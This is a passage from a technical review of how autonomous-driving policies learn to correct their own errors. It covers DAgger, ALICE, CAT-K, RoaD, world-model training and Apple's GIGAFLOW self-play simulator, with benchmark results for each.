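Two features of the set-up may have favoured the planner. It yielded 237,000 usable scenes, while the search through human drives yielded 147,000. Tian and colleagues also discarded targets that did badly on parts of the driving score they later used to test the policies, so targets from a planner that follows explicit driving rules may have suited the test especially well.

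A planner can also cause problems by using information the policy lacks. For example, it may brake at 5 m/s² for a cyclist hidden behind a parked van. The policy's camera shows only the van, and in nine out of ten scenes that look like this, there is no cyclist and the planner doesn't brake. A policy trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to brake at 0.5 m/s² past every such van. That is too weak to avoid hitting the cyclist, and more data from the same planner would not change it.

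*LEAD* (2025) found that such gaps between planner and policy measurably limit driving in CARLA. Part of the problem was that the policy received only a single point to aim for as its route. After changes that narrowed the gaps, the new policy more than doubled the best earlier results on two CARLA benchmarks. So a planner's action can be right for the situation and still be a poor training target for the policy.

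### Who drives and who corrects

*Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* (Karkus, Igl and colleagues, 2025), a survey from NVIDIA, classifies training methods by three choices: whose actions produce the new situations, what generates the environment's response, and whether the training objective is imitation, reward or a mixture. The table below applies this scheme to methods described so far, but replaces the broader objective with the source of the target.

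| Method | What takes the car off course | How the scene responds | Where the target comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's shifted cameras | A program shifts the recorded view | Warped camera images | Geometry: steer back within two seconds |
| DAgger | The policy, with some early help from the expert | The game or the real world | The expert |
| *Rectify, Don't Regret* | The policy | Log replay | The recorded path |
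| Goff and colleagues | The policy | Warped or generated video | A network that has seen the recorded future |
| Tian and colleagues | A program alters the human's path | Rendered images, with traffic that reacts | Similar human drives, or a planner |
| *Learning to drive from a world on rails* | Actions tried out in a learned model | Log replay | A reward, converted into action values |

These choices are largely independent. A method can provide poor targets for mistakes the policy made itself, or good targets for mistakes a program invented. Self-generated data, as used here, requires the policy itself to drive, which rules out the camera shifts and Tian and colleagues' altered paths.

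### Using the recorded actions again

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) examines what a learner can do with only stored demonstrations and a simulator, and no new targets. The answer depends largely on the density ratio, which is how often the policy is in a given situation divided by how often the expert was in it. C is the largest value of this ratio over all situations.

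They distinguish three regimes. In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, so with enough demonstrations its error goes to zero and C doesn't matter. Their analysis assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't cover the problems that continuous actions can cause when data is limited. In the middle regime, which they call "Goldilocks", the learner can't copy the expert perfectly, but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally, so C is finite. In the hard regime, the learner can't copy the expert perfectly and also reaches situations the expert never visits, so C is infinite.

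For behaviour cloning in the middle regime, Spencer and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most

min(T·C·u·ε, T²·ε)

with T and u as before and ε the error rate on the expert's data. The first term follows from the definition of C. No situation is more than C times as common for the policy as for the expert, so the policy's error rate when it drives is at most Cε. Each error costs at most u, and there are T steps. The second term is the worst-case limit derived earlier.

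Suppose the policy is off-centre in 1 step out of 100 and the expert was off-centre in 1 out of 10,000. Then C = 100. With T = 200, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, the first term is 200 × 100 × 1 × 0.001 = 20 and the second is 40, so the bound is 20. If the expert had been off-centre only once in 100,000 steps, the first term would be 200 and the bound would be 40.

Their remedy is a family of methods called ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts). The simplest version works like this:

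1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record which situations it gets into.
2. Estimate the density ratio for every situation in the demonstrations.
3. Retrain on the demonstrations, multiplying the error in each situation by its ratio.
4. Repeat, adding each round's weighted data to the earlier data, and keep the policy that does best on validation data.

Here the right actions come from the expert's recordings, and the simulator only shows which of them the policy most needs to get right. The policy then does worse than the expert by at most Tu(ε + γ), where ε is now the weighted error and γ is the error in the estimated ratios. With a weighted error of 0.001 and exact ratios, the bound drops from 20 to 0.2.

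But a weighted error of 0.001 is much harder to achieve than an ordinary one. The method can succeed only if the learner can move its mistakes to places where they matter less. Suppose a cloned policy gets every off-centre step wrong and 0.09% of the others, for an error of 0.001 on the demonstrations. When it drives, it is off-centre a hundred times as often, so its error rate rises to about 0.011 and it makes about 2.2 errors in a 200-step run. The bound of 20 is higher because it allows for all the errors on the demonstrations to fall off-centre, and here only a tenth of them can. Retraining with weights might produce a policy that gets 5% of the off-centre steps wrong and 0.2% of the others. Its error on the demonstrations is 0.002, twice that of the cloned policy, but in the same mix of situations on the road it makes only about 0.5 errors per run.

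The weights also make training depend heavily on a few recordings. In a collection the size of NVIDIA's, with 2.6 million images, one in 10,000 is 260 images, and each would count 100 times. Because the ratio estimates are imperfect too, Spencer and colleagues often shrink large weights by raising them to a power below 1. A power of one half reduces a weight of 100 to 10.

The ALICE paper reports no experiment in which ALICE beats behaviour cloning, because cloning already did nearly as well as the expert on most of the standard benchmarks tested. On Walker2d, cloning scored 5,349 and the expert 5,496. The paper concludes that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime and cannot test the method. Its suggestion that the middle regime is common in real applications is a guess. *CW-ERM*, a related method for urban driving, uses simulator runs to reweight the demonstrations and reports significant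 improvements in closed-loop driving.

In the hard regime, reweighting can't help, because there is no recorded action to reweight. Spencer and colleagues conclude that a learner with only demonstrations and a simulator must then go back to the expert, as DAgger does. A reward, a planner or a rule for rejoining the recorded path would also work, because each adds information about what the car should do.

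### Matching where the expert goes

One way to get a target from demonstrations and a simulator alone is to treat the expert's usual situations as the goal. The policy then learns to choose actions that lead to situations like those in the recordings. When the car is half a metre off centre, steering left would score well because it leads back to where human drivers usually drive, even though no human ever steered left from there.

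Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a popular version, trains a second network to distinguish the policy's situations and actions from the expert's, and rewards the policy when that network classifies its behavior as the expert's. Training two networks against each other can be unstable. When Elliker and colleagues tried GAIL on their railway data, every run ended with a policy that always predicted the same action, despite several standard fixes.

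Spencer and colleagues analyse another version, which compares the situations one step later with the expert's. It does not need a finite C, so it can work even where the expert never went. But its guarantee holds only if the policy can always return to the expert's range of situations in a single step. A car half a metre off centre can't do that at ten steps per second, since NVIDIA's training targets allowed two seconds, or twenty steps, for the return.

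In a constructed example where recovery takes k steps, both this method and ALICE can still have a cost that grows with T²ε, while DAgger's cost grows only with kTε.

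## What happens when driving policies are fine-tuned on their own simulated drives?

Fine-tuning is further training of a policy that already works, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data. In most of the experiments below, a policy learns from human recordings by behaviour cloning, drives in a simulator, and then trains on those simulated drives. Most methods use the recorded path to decide what the policy should have done, so it matters how far the simulated car strays from that path.

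### CAT-K: drive near the recording, aim for it

A traffic model controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulated scene. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024; not the Zhang whose team studied noise injection) aimed to improve a model called SMART-tiny, which has 7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Every half second, for each road user, SMART-tiny gives a probability to each of 2,048 short moves and picks one.

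If the model simply followed its own choices, it might go straight on at a junction where the recorded car turned left. The move that best returned it to the recording would then be a swerve towards the side road, and the model would learn to swerve. CAT-K, short for Closest Among Top-K, keeps the simulated drive near the recording so that this rarely happens:

1. From the road user's current simulated position, the model gives every move a probability.
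2. CAT-K keeps the K likeliest moves (32 in the main experiment).
3. The road user makes whichever of those K moves ends closest to the next recorded position.
4. The training target is the move that ends closest to that position out of all 2,048, however unlikely the model thought it was.
5. The simulation continues from the new position, and training then raises the probability of the targets.

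In one step with invented numbers, a car is 0.5 m to the right of its recorded path, the list has only five moves, and K is 3.

| Move | Probability | Distance from the recording afterwards | Among the three likeliest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m left | 3% | 0 m | No |
| 0.25 m left | 12% | 0.25 m | Yes |
| Straight on | 50% | 0.5 m | Yes |
| 0.25 m right | 30% | 0.75 m | Yes |
| 0.5 m right | 5% | 1 m | No |

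The car moves 0.25 m left, the best of the model's three most likely moves, but the training target is 0.5 m left. The model gave that target a probability of only 0.03, so the log-loss is −log(0.03), or about 3.5, compared with 0.7 if the target had been "straight on". This step therefore pushes the model strongly towards the larger correction. The next step starts 0.25 m off the path and provides another correction to learn.

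With K = 1, the car would go straight on and stay half a metre off the recorded path, while with K = 5 it would return to the path at once. If K always covers the whole list of moves, the car strays from the recorded path only as far as the coarseness of the moves makes it, and the method turns back into behaviour cloning. K therefore controls how much of the policy's own error enters the training data.

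The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores traffic models by how closely their simulations match how people really moved. Each model simulates every scene 32 times, for eight seconds each time. The published SMART-tiny scored 0.7591, and a 102-million-parameter model from the same family scored 0.7614. After CAT-K fine-tuning, SMART-tiny scored 0.7702, which put it first on the leaderboard at the time.

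Most of that improvement came from better-tuned behaviour cloning rather than the simulated drives. After a long search for better settings, Zhang and colleagues retrained SMART-tiny by behaviour cloning alone, and it scored 0.7671. CAT-K therefore added only 0.0031 of the 0.0111 gain, though this is still a little more than the 0.0023 that the published models gained from a 14-fold increase in size.

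The team also fine-tuned a single cloned model in several ways and compared the results on 880 validation scenes. The starting model scored 0.7581. More behaviour cloning raised the score to 0.7590, and CAT-K raised it to 0.7616. Training on random deviations from the recorded path, with targets that led back to it, gave 0.7562 at best. Using the model's own probabilities to choose among those deviations gave 0.7596. This ordering is consistent with the policy's own mistakes being more useful than invented ones, but the differences are tiny.

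Fine-tuning on unguided drives lowered the model's score by far more than CAT-K raised it. The score fell to 0.6361 when the model always made its most likely move and trained on moves leading back to the recording. A version that sampled from the five most likely moves reached only 0.6860, even after the team discarded positions too far from the recording. These drives contained many of the model's own errors, but often paired them with the wrong corrections.

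A separate experiment trained a policy to drive one car by choosing among 16 movements at each step. CAT-K with K = 3 cut its collision rate from 5.7% to 4.2% and its off-road rate from 0.53% to 0.35%. Unguided drives cut collisions almost as much, to 4.3%, but raised the off-road rate to 1.4%. A single car has fewer reasonable options than a street of pedestrians and cyclists, so its unguided drives probably stray into a different manoeuvre less often. With K = 8, which keeps the car very close to the recording, the collision rate rose to 7.7%. Further behaviour cloning, which adds no new situations, gave 6.0%, so a lack of new situations can't fully explain the rise.

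### RoaD: treating the guided drive as a demonstration

CAT-K works by searching a list of moves, but many camera-based driving policies produce a whole path several seconds long. A controller then follows that path with some delay and error, which makes it hard to calculate the exact output that would bring the car back. *RoaD*, whose name stands for Rollouts as Demonstrations, does without a separately calculated correction. It guides the simulated drive and then trains the policy to copy that drive:

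1. The policy produces 64 candidate paths from the current camera images.
2. A program compares each one with the recorded path over the next two seconds, using the average distance between the corners of the car, and picks the closest.
3. If even that path is more than 3 m away by this measure, the program blends it into the recording over three seconds.
4. The car starts along the resulting path, the simulator renders what its cameras would now see, and the cycle repeats.
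5. After the drive, the policy trains by behaviour cloning on the rendered images and the path that the car actually took.

For example, suppose the best candidate stays 4 m to the right of the recording. The blended path is 2.7 m to the right after one second, 1.3 m after two, and back on the recording after three.

The corrections in this data come either from paths that the policy already produces occasionally or from the blending. If each candidate has a 5% chance of leading back towards the recording, the chance that at least one of 64 independent candidates does so is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. Selection can therefore turn a rare good response into a common training example. If the policy never produces such a path, only the blending can supply one.

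The policy in the main experiment had already trained on 20,000 hours of human driving from 25 countries. It then drove in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded streets as three-dimensional scenes and renders them from the car's new position. NVIDIA's researchers ran three 20-second drives in each of 8,251 scenes, for a total of about 138 hours, equal to 0.7% of the original training data. They kept the part of the network that processes images fixed so that it would not adapt too closely to flaws in the rendering.

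The test used 920 other scenes, again with three drives in each. Other road users moved as they had in the recorded logs. The driving score is the average number of kilometres between incidents. An incident is either a collision for which the policy is responsible or a departure from the area inside the lane markings.

| Policy | Driving score | Collision rate | Off-road rate | Average distance |
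|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.444 | 5.3% | 28.3% | 149 m |
| More behaviour cloning on real driving | 0.422 | 6.3% | 27.8% | 144 m |
| Human drives re-rendered in the simulator | 0.499 | 4.6% | 25.8% | 152 m |
| RoaD | 0.630 | 2.4% | 21.0% | 147 m |
| RoaD without expert guidance | 0.485 | 5.8% | 25.4% | 151 m |
| RoaD without blending | 0.503 | 5.2% | 24.9% | 151 m |
| RoaD, trained for 10,000 steps instead of 4,200 | 0.610 | 4.2% | 20.4% | 150 m |
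| RoaD, second round of drives and fine-tuning | 0.661 | 4.2% | 19.7% | 158 m |

The collision rate fell by more than half, from about 145 of the 2,760 test drives to 66. But most of the improvement in the driving score came from better lane-keeping. Total incidents fell by about 10 per hundred drives, from 33.6 to 23.4, and about 7 of those 10 were departures from the marked lanes.

More behaviour cloning on real recordings did not help, so extra training alone can't explain the gain. Fine-tuning on re-rendered human drives is a stricter comparison, because the policy sees the same simulated streets without any of its own mistakes. This produced 29% of the improvement in driving score, so about that much may come from getting used to rendered images. The guided drives add the rest.

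Removing the expert guidance eliminated the reduction in collisions. The collision rate was 5.8%, no better than before fine-tuning, and the driving score was slightly lower than with the re-rendered human drives. Reaching new situations was therefore not enough, because RoaD trains the policy to copy whatever it did in its simulated drives, including its own errors when nothing guided it towards good behaviour.

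Removing the blending did nearly as much harm, so choosing the best of 64 candidates was not enough by itself, at least for this policy. This may be because, as *RoaD* suggests, training a car to drive safely and predictably leaves little variety in its candidate paths. In traffic simulation, where the models produce much more varied behaviour, the method needed no blending and finished within 0.0001 of CAT-K on the leaderboard.

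The number of candidate paths and the number of drives per scene made less difference than these two components. The driving score was 0.579 with 16 candidate paths and 0.640 with 128. It was 0.590 with one drive per scene, 0.630 with three and 0.632 with nine. All of these versions scored higher and collided less often than the original policy, but none matched the standard version's 2.4% collision rate. That rate comes from about 66 collisions in 2,760 drives, so small differences between the versions may be due to chance.

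A second round of drives and fine-tuning raised the driving score to 0.661, but the collision rate rose to 4.2%, or about 116 of the 2,760 drives. Collisions and crossed lane markings together rose slightly, from 23.4 to 23.9 per hundred drives. The score improved only because the car travelled 7% further. The score also counts a crossed lane marking the same as a crash, so a developer who chose the highest-scoring policy would have chosen the one with more collisions.

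Training for 10,000 steps on the original drives also brought the collision rate back to 4.2%. *RoaD* suggests that training for too long hurts because the fine-tuning data no longer includes the original human driving. This could also have hurt the second round. The policy may also have copied its own remaining bad habits in that round, because its drives again served as demonstrations. The results don't separate these causes.

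RoaD's collision figures leave out some events, including any that happen more than 4 m from the recorded path. The improvement is also smaller in a different simulator.

### Unguided drives that still work

*Rectify, Don't Regret* lets the simulated car drift and still trains it to return to the recorded path. The method provides some guidance at the start, so it may not contradict CAT-K's bad results with unguided drives. The model predicts several possible paths for the next six seconds, each from a different output of the network, and training follows only the output whose first path is closest to the recording. If the recorded car turned left, the simulated car usually starts by turning left too.

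Training drives also last only six seconds. The model predicts again every two seconds, so each drive adds two predictions from positions that the car reached by itself. The rest of the training uses recorded positions. Both kinds of example are present from the beginning, whereas CAT-K and RoaD add their simulated drives after behaviour cloning has finished.

The benefit depends on how often the model makes a new prediction during the test. When it predicts once and follows that path for six seconds, ordinary and closed-loop training give almost identical collision rates on the nuScenes driving recordings (2.97% and 2.96%). With a new prediction every half second, the ordinary model's rate rises to the 4.0% given earlier, while the closed-loop-trained model's rises only to 3.1%. Closed-loop training therefore mostly removed the harm from the model reacting to its own errors, without making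 individual predictions safer.

The timing of the collisions also fits this. When the two models made a new prediction every half second, their collision rates were the same for the first 1.5 seconds. A gap then opened and reached 1.7 percentage points after six seconds. Better handling of accumulated errors should produce a gap that grows with time, whereas better general driving skill should make a difference from the start.

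Fine-tuning reduced failures on two other sets of recordings, by more on DeepScenario than on Argoverse 2. DeepScenario contains drone recordings of busy junctions. With a prediction every half second, the collision rate there fell from 4.5% to 2.9% and the off-road rate from 22.3% to 8.6%. On Argoverse 2, with a different network, collisions fell from 2.8% to 2.4% and off-road driving from 16.7% to 15.1%. All these models receive the positions of road users and a map instead of camera images, so the experiments don't test the effect of rendering flaws.

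When predictions were made every half second, choosing a new output at every step, as CAT-K chooses a new move, led to an average error of 12.5 m in the car's final position, compared with 7.9 m when training stayed with one output. The proposed reason is that an output trained from a position that another output produced is penalized for the other output's error. Switching outputs led to more collisions at half-second intervals but fewer at two-second intervals.

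Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would change the total error. If the gradient passes through the car's simulated movement, training can reduce a later error by changing an earlier prediction, so that the car arrives somewhere easier to predict from. *Rectify, Don't Regret* calls this regretting the mistake, and cuts the gradient after each movement so that the model has to correct the car from where it is.

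Without the cut, each model had its lowest collision rate at the prediction interval used in its training (1.5, 2 or 3 seconds). With the cut, models also did well at shorter intervals they had not trained on. This fits the idea that they had learned a more general way of correcting errors, although the experiment did not directly measure what the gradients changed.

### Adding a teacher that knows the map

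A planning program that reads the simulator's map can supply corrections even where the recording can't. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026) used one to fine-tune openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system. The shipped model keeps its lane and follows the car in front but can't turn at junctions. The team first trained it on human recordings and gave it a route to follow. This stage included views from up to 1 m off the recorded path, similar to the shifted images Pomerleau and NVIDIA used.

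The model then drove in AlpaSim over five rounds. In three of them, whenever it drifted, the program calculated a smooth 2-to-3-second path back to the route's centre line, adjusted for where the human had driven in the lane. The program gave no target if the car was more than 5 m or 60 degrees off, or if no return path was comfortable enough. In the other two rounds, training only penalised planned paths that came too close to obstacles or the edge of the road.

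The test had 433 scenes. A drive scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least 4 m outside its route. Here is why the drives failed at each stage:

| Cause of the zero score | openpilot as shipped | After human recordings | After its own drives as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the road or the route | 132 | 56 | 16 |
| At-fault front collision | 38 | 15 | 15 |
| Other | 77 | 20 | 4 |
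| Total | 247 | 91 | 35 |

Training on human recordings removed most of the failures, largely because the shipped model had no proper way to follow a route. Training on the policy's own drives then reduced failures from 91 to 35. Departures from the road or route fell by more than two thirds, but front collisions did not change. This pattern is expected, because the program taught the car to steer back but not to slow down.

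When Gao and colleagues left out the examples with steering corrections, performance fell close to the level reached after training on human recordings. The penalty for driving too close to things helped without those examples but had no measurable benefit with them. These comparisons are stronger evidence that the policy learned corrections than the overall score, which rose from 0.377 for the shipped model to 0.907.

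To avoid front collisions, the policy relied heavily on a conventional rule that limits speed behind another vehicle. Without this rule, 76 of the 433 drives ended in a front collision. The team also used the test scenes to choose its method, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic. However, an earlier version of the policy came third in NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim challenge, which ranked entries on a private test.

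Unlike RoaD's second round, each of the five rounds restarted from the shipped model and trained on all the drives collected so far and on recordings of human driving. This should reduce the risk that the policy forgets how to drive normally. The final training run took about one hour on a single graphics processor, and the whole process took about 36 hours.

*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) also collected expert corrections where the policy went wrong. It uses short forecasts of the car's motion to decide when the expert should take over and what it should do. It beat SimLingo, a camera-based policy, by 5 points on the Bench2Drive benchmark. On Longest6 v2, which tests long routes, it scored 45 to SimLingo's 22. The larger gain on long routes is what we would expect if errors compound, although the two benchmarks are too different for an exact comparison.

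Training a camera-based policy by trial and error takes a lot of computation because the simulator must render images for every trial. *OPTED* (2026) therefore uses a reward to train a teacher without rendering, then uses the teacher to label the situations that the camera-based policy reaches. The simulator renders images only for the camera-based policy's drives, and supervised training needs far fewer drives than trial and error does.

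### Driving inside a learned world model

The simulators described so far calculate where the car goes and render the scene around it. A world model is instead a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what happens after each action. Some predict camera images, while others predict a compressed description of the scene.

Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a driving policy with a world model that compresses each situation into 512 numbers. During training, the policy chooses an action and the world model predicts the next 512 numbers. Training penalises the difference between this prediction and the numbers for the situation the expert actually reached. Because the gradient passes through the world model, the policy learns which earlier actions would have brought the car closer to the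 expert's situation.

No one has to label corrective steering angles. The system feeds some of the predicted situations back in as the start of the next step, so the policy trains on situations that the recordings don't contain. This is a version of matching where the expert goes. The method also lets later errors change earlier actions, which *Rectify, Don't Regret* advises against. Popov and colleagues did not test their policy with a different interval between decisions.

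In one town of the CARLA simulator, Popov and colleagues' policy completed 80% of routes without a crash, compared with 30% for a behaviour-cloned version. The differences in driving score (80 against 70) and average distance (0.9 km against 0.8 km) were smaller. The cloned version lacked both the world model and the random variation in the compressed situations. Adding random variation to it helped only slightly, which suggests the world model was the main cause of the difference. Popov and colleagues report that, in their experience, cloning with ten times as much data did not stop the drifting.

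In a direct test of recovery, a program took over the steering for 0.3 seconds at a time and turned it 30 degrees to one side. On a route with two right-angle turns, the cloned policy hit a guardrail after the second disturbance, while the policy trained with the world model finished the route. In other runs, it returned to normal driving from the pavement and the oncoming lane.

These examples were selected, so they do not show how often the policy succeeds. They are still surprising, because each training episode lasted only 1.2 seconds. A car drifting sideways at 17 cm per second, as in the earlier example of a slightly wrong heading, moves about 20 cm in that time. The policy seems to have recovered from much larger errors than it could have built up gradually in training. Popov and colleagues think this works because similar situations lie close together in the compressed description,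 so even unfamiliar situations have a direction back towards normal driving.

Goff and colleagues at comma.ai trained a policy on images from a world model instead. They had also built a simulator that shifts real images using estimated distances, but it worked only within about 4 m of the recorded position and could not show other drivers reacting. The world model was trained on up to 400,000 one-minute clips, or about 6,700 hours of driving. They used policies trained in both simulators in a driver-assistance product, and believe the world-model policy was the first trained on its own drives in a world model to reach real roads.

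A simulator that predicts outcomes can also help a policy while it drives, without teaching it a correction. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with drives by existing policies in reconstructed scenes. They rotated, shortened and slightly disturbed the planned paths, and kept the most successful results. They used this data to train an adapter that adjusts the policy's path and a value model that estimates how well each possible path will turn out. During a test drive, the car follows the path with the highest estimate.

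With both the adapter and the value model, a policy called UniAD improved from 22.2 to 60.9 out of 100 in unfamiliar scenes. It scored the same with the value model alone, so the gain in ordinary driving came from choosing better among possible paths rather than from training the policy to produce better ones. The adapter did help in ten scenes where another vehicle behaved dangerously, raising the share of the route that the car completed by about 20%. Two other policies that Lin and colleagues trained on the same simulated data, without a value model, scored only about 35 in the unfamiliar scenes, though they also used different networks.

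Car makers and their suppliers have since moved towards training with rewards inside world models. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports substantially fewer collisions and more completed scenarios in closed-loop simulation after this kind of fine-tuning. Rahmani and colleagues warn that a policy can learn to exploit the world model's errors, choosing actions that look excellent in the predicted future but fail in the real one. Road tests can help detect this problem. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes early tests in which the developer's own test drivers noticed better driving after such training. Their impressions can't show whether the car had learned to correct its mistakes or just made fewer of them.

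## Can a policy learn corrections from simulated traffic and a reward alone?

Nearly all the policies in the previous section learned partly from recordings of human driving. Self-play can work without them. Copies of one policy control the cars in a simulator, and training changes the policy so that each copy earns more reward. The policy has no expert actions to imitate, so this is reinforcement learning. It is also the extreme case of self-generated data, because all the training data comes from the policy's own rollouts.

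An untrained policy acts almost at random, so it makes many mistakes at first, and it has no examples of good driving to copy. If it still learns to recover from its mistakes, then a simulator and a reward are enough to teach corrections without demonstrations. This would not prove that imitation-trained policies are limited by a lack of corrections, because self-play also changes much else about training.

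### How GIGAFLOW produces unusual situations

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving policy in GIGAFLOW, a self-play simulator from Apple. Training covered 1.6 billion km of simulated driving and took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 agents. A single network with about three million parameters controls every agent, whether car, lorry, cyclist or pedestrian. The agents receive the positions and speeds of nearby road users, along with points that mark the lanes and road edges, instead of camera images.

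The simulator places each agent at a random point on the road, facing a random direction, and gives it a destination. It is therefore normal for a car to start half a metre to the right of the lane centre or pointing at the kerb.

The reward adds points for reaching the destination and subtracts them for collisions, leaving the road, crossing red lights, harsh acceleration and straying from the lane, among other things. As in the earlier four-second example, steering back towards the centre earns a higher reward over the seconds that follow.

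GIGAFLOW draws most of the reward's weights at random for each agent. The basic penalty for a collision ranges from 0 to 3, so some drivers take far more risks than others. Another setting shifts an agent's preferred line by up to half a metre to either side of the lane centre. In the resulting traffic, some cars run red lights and a few drive against the flow. Each agent observes its own reward weights but not its neighbours', so it has to cope with bad driving that it can't predict. Because all agents train the same network, the policy learns from both sides of an encounter, as the car that cuts in and as the car that has to avoid it.

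The simulator also scales the strength of each vehicle's throttle and steering by a factor between 0.8 and 1.25 and adds noise to its motion, so the same command can leave a car in slightly different places. The policy has to correct the difference at its next decision, 0.3 seconds later. This noise has much the same effect as the random disturbances in the noise-injection experiments, except that the policy learns the correction from a reward instead of an expert.

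GIGAFLOW deliberately makes some agents drive badly. Up to 5% occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. It leaves these agents' runs out of the training data, so the policy practises avoiding bad drivers without learning to drive like them. Codevilla and colleagues similarly kept their injected steering errors out of the training targets so that their policy wouldn't learn to make them.

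As the policy improves, most of its experience becomes uneventful, so GIGAFLOW filters the data before each round of training. A second network, called the critic, predicts the return from each situation. The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it turned out than the critic predicted. The filter discards every action whose advantage has a magnitude below 1% of the recent maximum, which removes about 80% of the data.

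If the policy already steers back reliably from half a metre off centre, the critic predicts the recovery, the advantage is close to zero, and the filter drops the example. The filter keeps examples of recovering on a bend if the policy still sometimes hits the kerb there, because the outcomes differ from the critic's prediction. The policy therefore trains on corrections it has not yet mastered. ALICE weighted certain recorded situations more heavily for a similar reason, but GIGAFLOW can generate as many new examples as needed.

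The filter more than doubled training speed, from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps per second. It also seems to have produced a better policy. In shorter training runs, the policy trained without the filter levelled off at a substantially lower score on one of the CARLA tests, and in up to 5% of cases in self-play it didn't reach its destination in time. So including rare situations in the data may not be enough if routine driving swamps them.

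### Scores and remaining collisions

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks without further training. The CARLA tests use routes of one to three kilometres with staged hazards, such as a pedestrian running into the road. nuPlan and Waymax use scenes of 8 to 14 seconds from real recordings. In these scenes, a simple program controls the other cars so that they can react.

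| Benchmark | Best earlier method in the comparison | Its score | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three tests) | A hand-written planner | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan | Diffusion-ES, a planner built on a diffusion model | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | A behaviour-cloned policy | 94.3 | 99.2 |

The CARLA roads were partly familiar to the policy because it trained on stretched and mirrored versions of eight CARLA maps. The roads in nuPlan and Waymax were new. The CARLA result also provides little evidence about how the policy compares with imitation, since it was tested there against a rule-based driver that also had access to exact positions.

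The most direct comparison with imitation is on Waymax, where the behaviour-cloned policy collided in 4.6% of scenes and left the road in 1.1%, while GIGAFLOW's policy did each in 0.43%. However, the two policies differ in their networks and amount of experience as well as in how they learned. The results may also depend on details of the training method, since *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports far lower scores on CARLA with a similar one.

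The Apple team watched recordings of the collisions that remained. In nuPlan, the car collided in 15 of 1,118 scenes. The team attributed nine of these collisions to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as another road user appearing inside the car. In four, a pedestrian who could not react walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving away. In the last two, another driver had broken a traffic-light rule.

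In Waymax, the policy's car was in 187 collisions across 44,097 scenes. The reviewers blamed 55.6% on unavoidable behaviour by other simulated cars, such as swerving into the policy's car, and 41.7% on scenes that began mid-collision. They judged that the policy could have avoided the remaining five. In CARLA, they attributed about 70% of all recorded infractions to traffic jams caused by the benchmark's own cars, pedestrians and cyclists who darted out, and imprecise checks at stop signs and red lights.

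The developers judged for themselves which collisions were avoidable, although they published videos of every case. Even by their count, the policy had five avoidable collisions in 44,097 eight-second scenes, or about one every 20 hours of driving, whereas it averaged 17.5 years between incidents in traffic made up of its own copies. Some of the five also involved perception errors or aggressive simulated drivers. Still, the gap suggests that the policy's recoveries work less well when the other drivers aren't copies of itself.

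### When the skills appear

One diagnostic test blocked all but one lane of a motorway, so every car had to merge into the remaining lane. Copies of the policy controlled all the cars, and the team repeated the test at different stages of training. The table counts experience in transitions, where one transition is one agent's movement over 0.3 seconds.

| Transitions | Equivalent driving time | What happened at the blockage |
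|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 1 year | Cars left their lanes and crashed |
| 10⁹ | 10 years | Cars drove forward and avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through |
| 5 × 10⁹ | 48 years | Some cars merged across several lanes, but those in the leftmost lane usually failed |
| 10¹⁰ | 95 years | Cars in the leftmost lane sometimes merged |
| 10¹¹ | 950 years | Every car got through without an incident |

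A harder test, in which three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights, took 10¹² transitions to master.

After the equivalent of a year of driving, the policy still could not stay in its lane. DAgger's kart policy needed only fifteen laps of training data, but its task was much easier and an expert labeled the right actions. Self-play is practical because simulated experience is cheap. At under $5 per million km, GIGAFLOW's whole training run cost less than $8,000.

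Other tests measured how the policy responded to sudden danger. A scripted car near the policy's car either kept a constant speed or did something unexpected. When it cut in, the policy changed lanes to avoid it. When a car accelerated towards it from behind, the policy briefly moved into the oncoming lane to get out of the way. No person had demonstrated either manoeuvre, but both were responses to other drivers' errors. The team did not push the policy's own car off its line and count how often it recovered, which would have been a more direct test of the kind of correction that imitation-trained policies lack.

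### What human driving data adds

GIGAFLOW's policy scored 0.62 on the Waymo realism test described earlier. Its collision score was better than those of nine of the ten listed methods that had learned from human recordings, but its speed score, which reflects how closely it matches the speeds people choose, was worse than those of all ten.

A reward for arriving without a crash leaves many choices open, such as which car goes first at a narrow gap. Copies of one policy can settle on any habit and still avoid crashing into each other, because they all share it. Human drivers who don't share that habit may react in ways the policy has never encountered.

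Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving it takes to fix this. Their reward is deliberately bare: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and nothing else. They first trained a small behaviour-cloned policy, which they call the anchor, on as little as 30 minutes of driving. A new policy then learned by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, with an added penalty for acting differently from the anchor:

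λ · Σ τ(a) · log(τ(a) / π(a))

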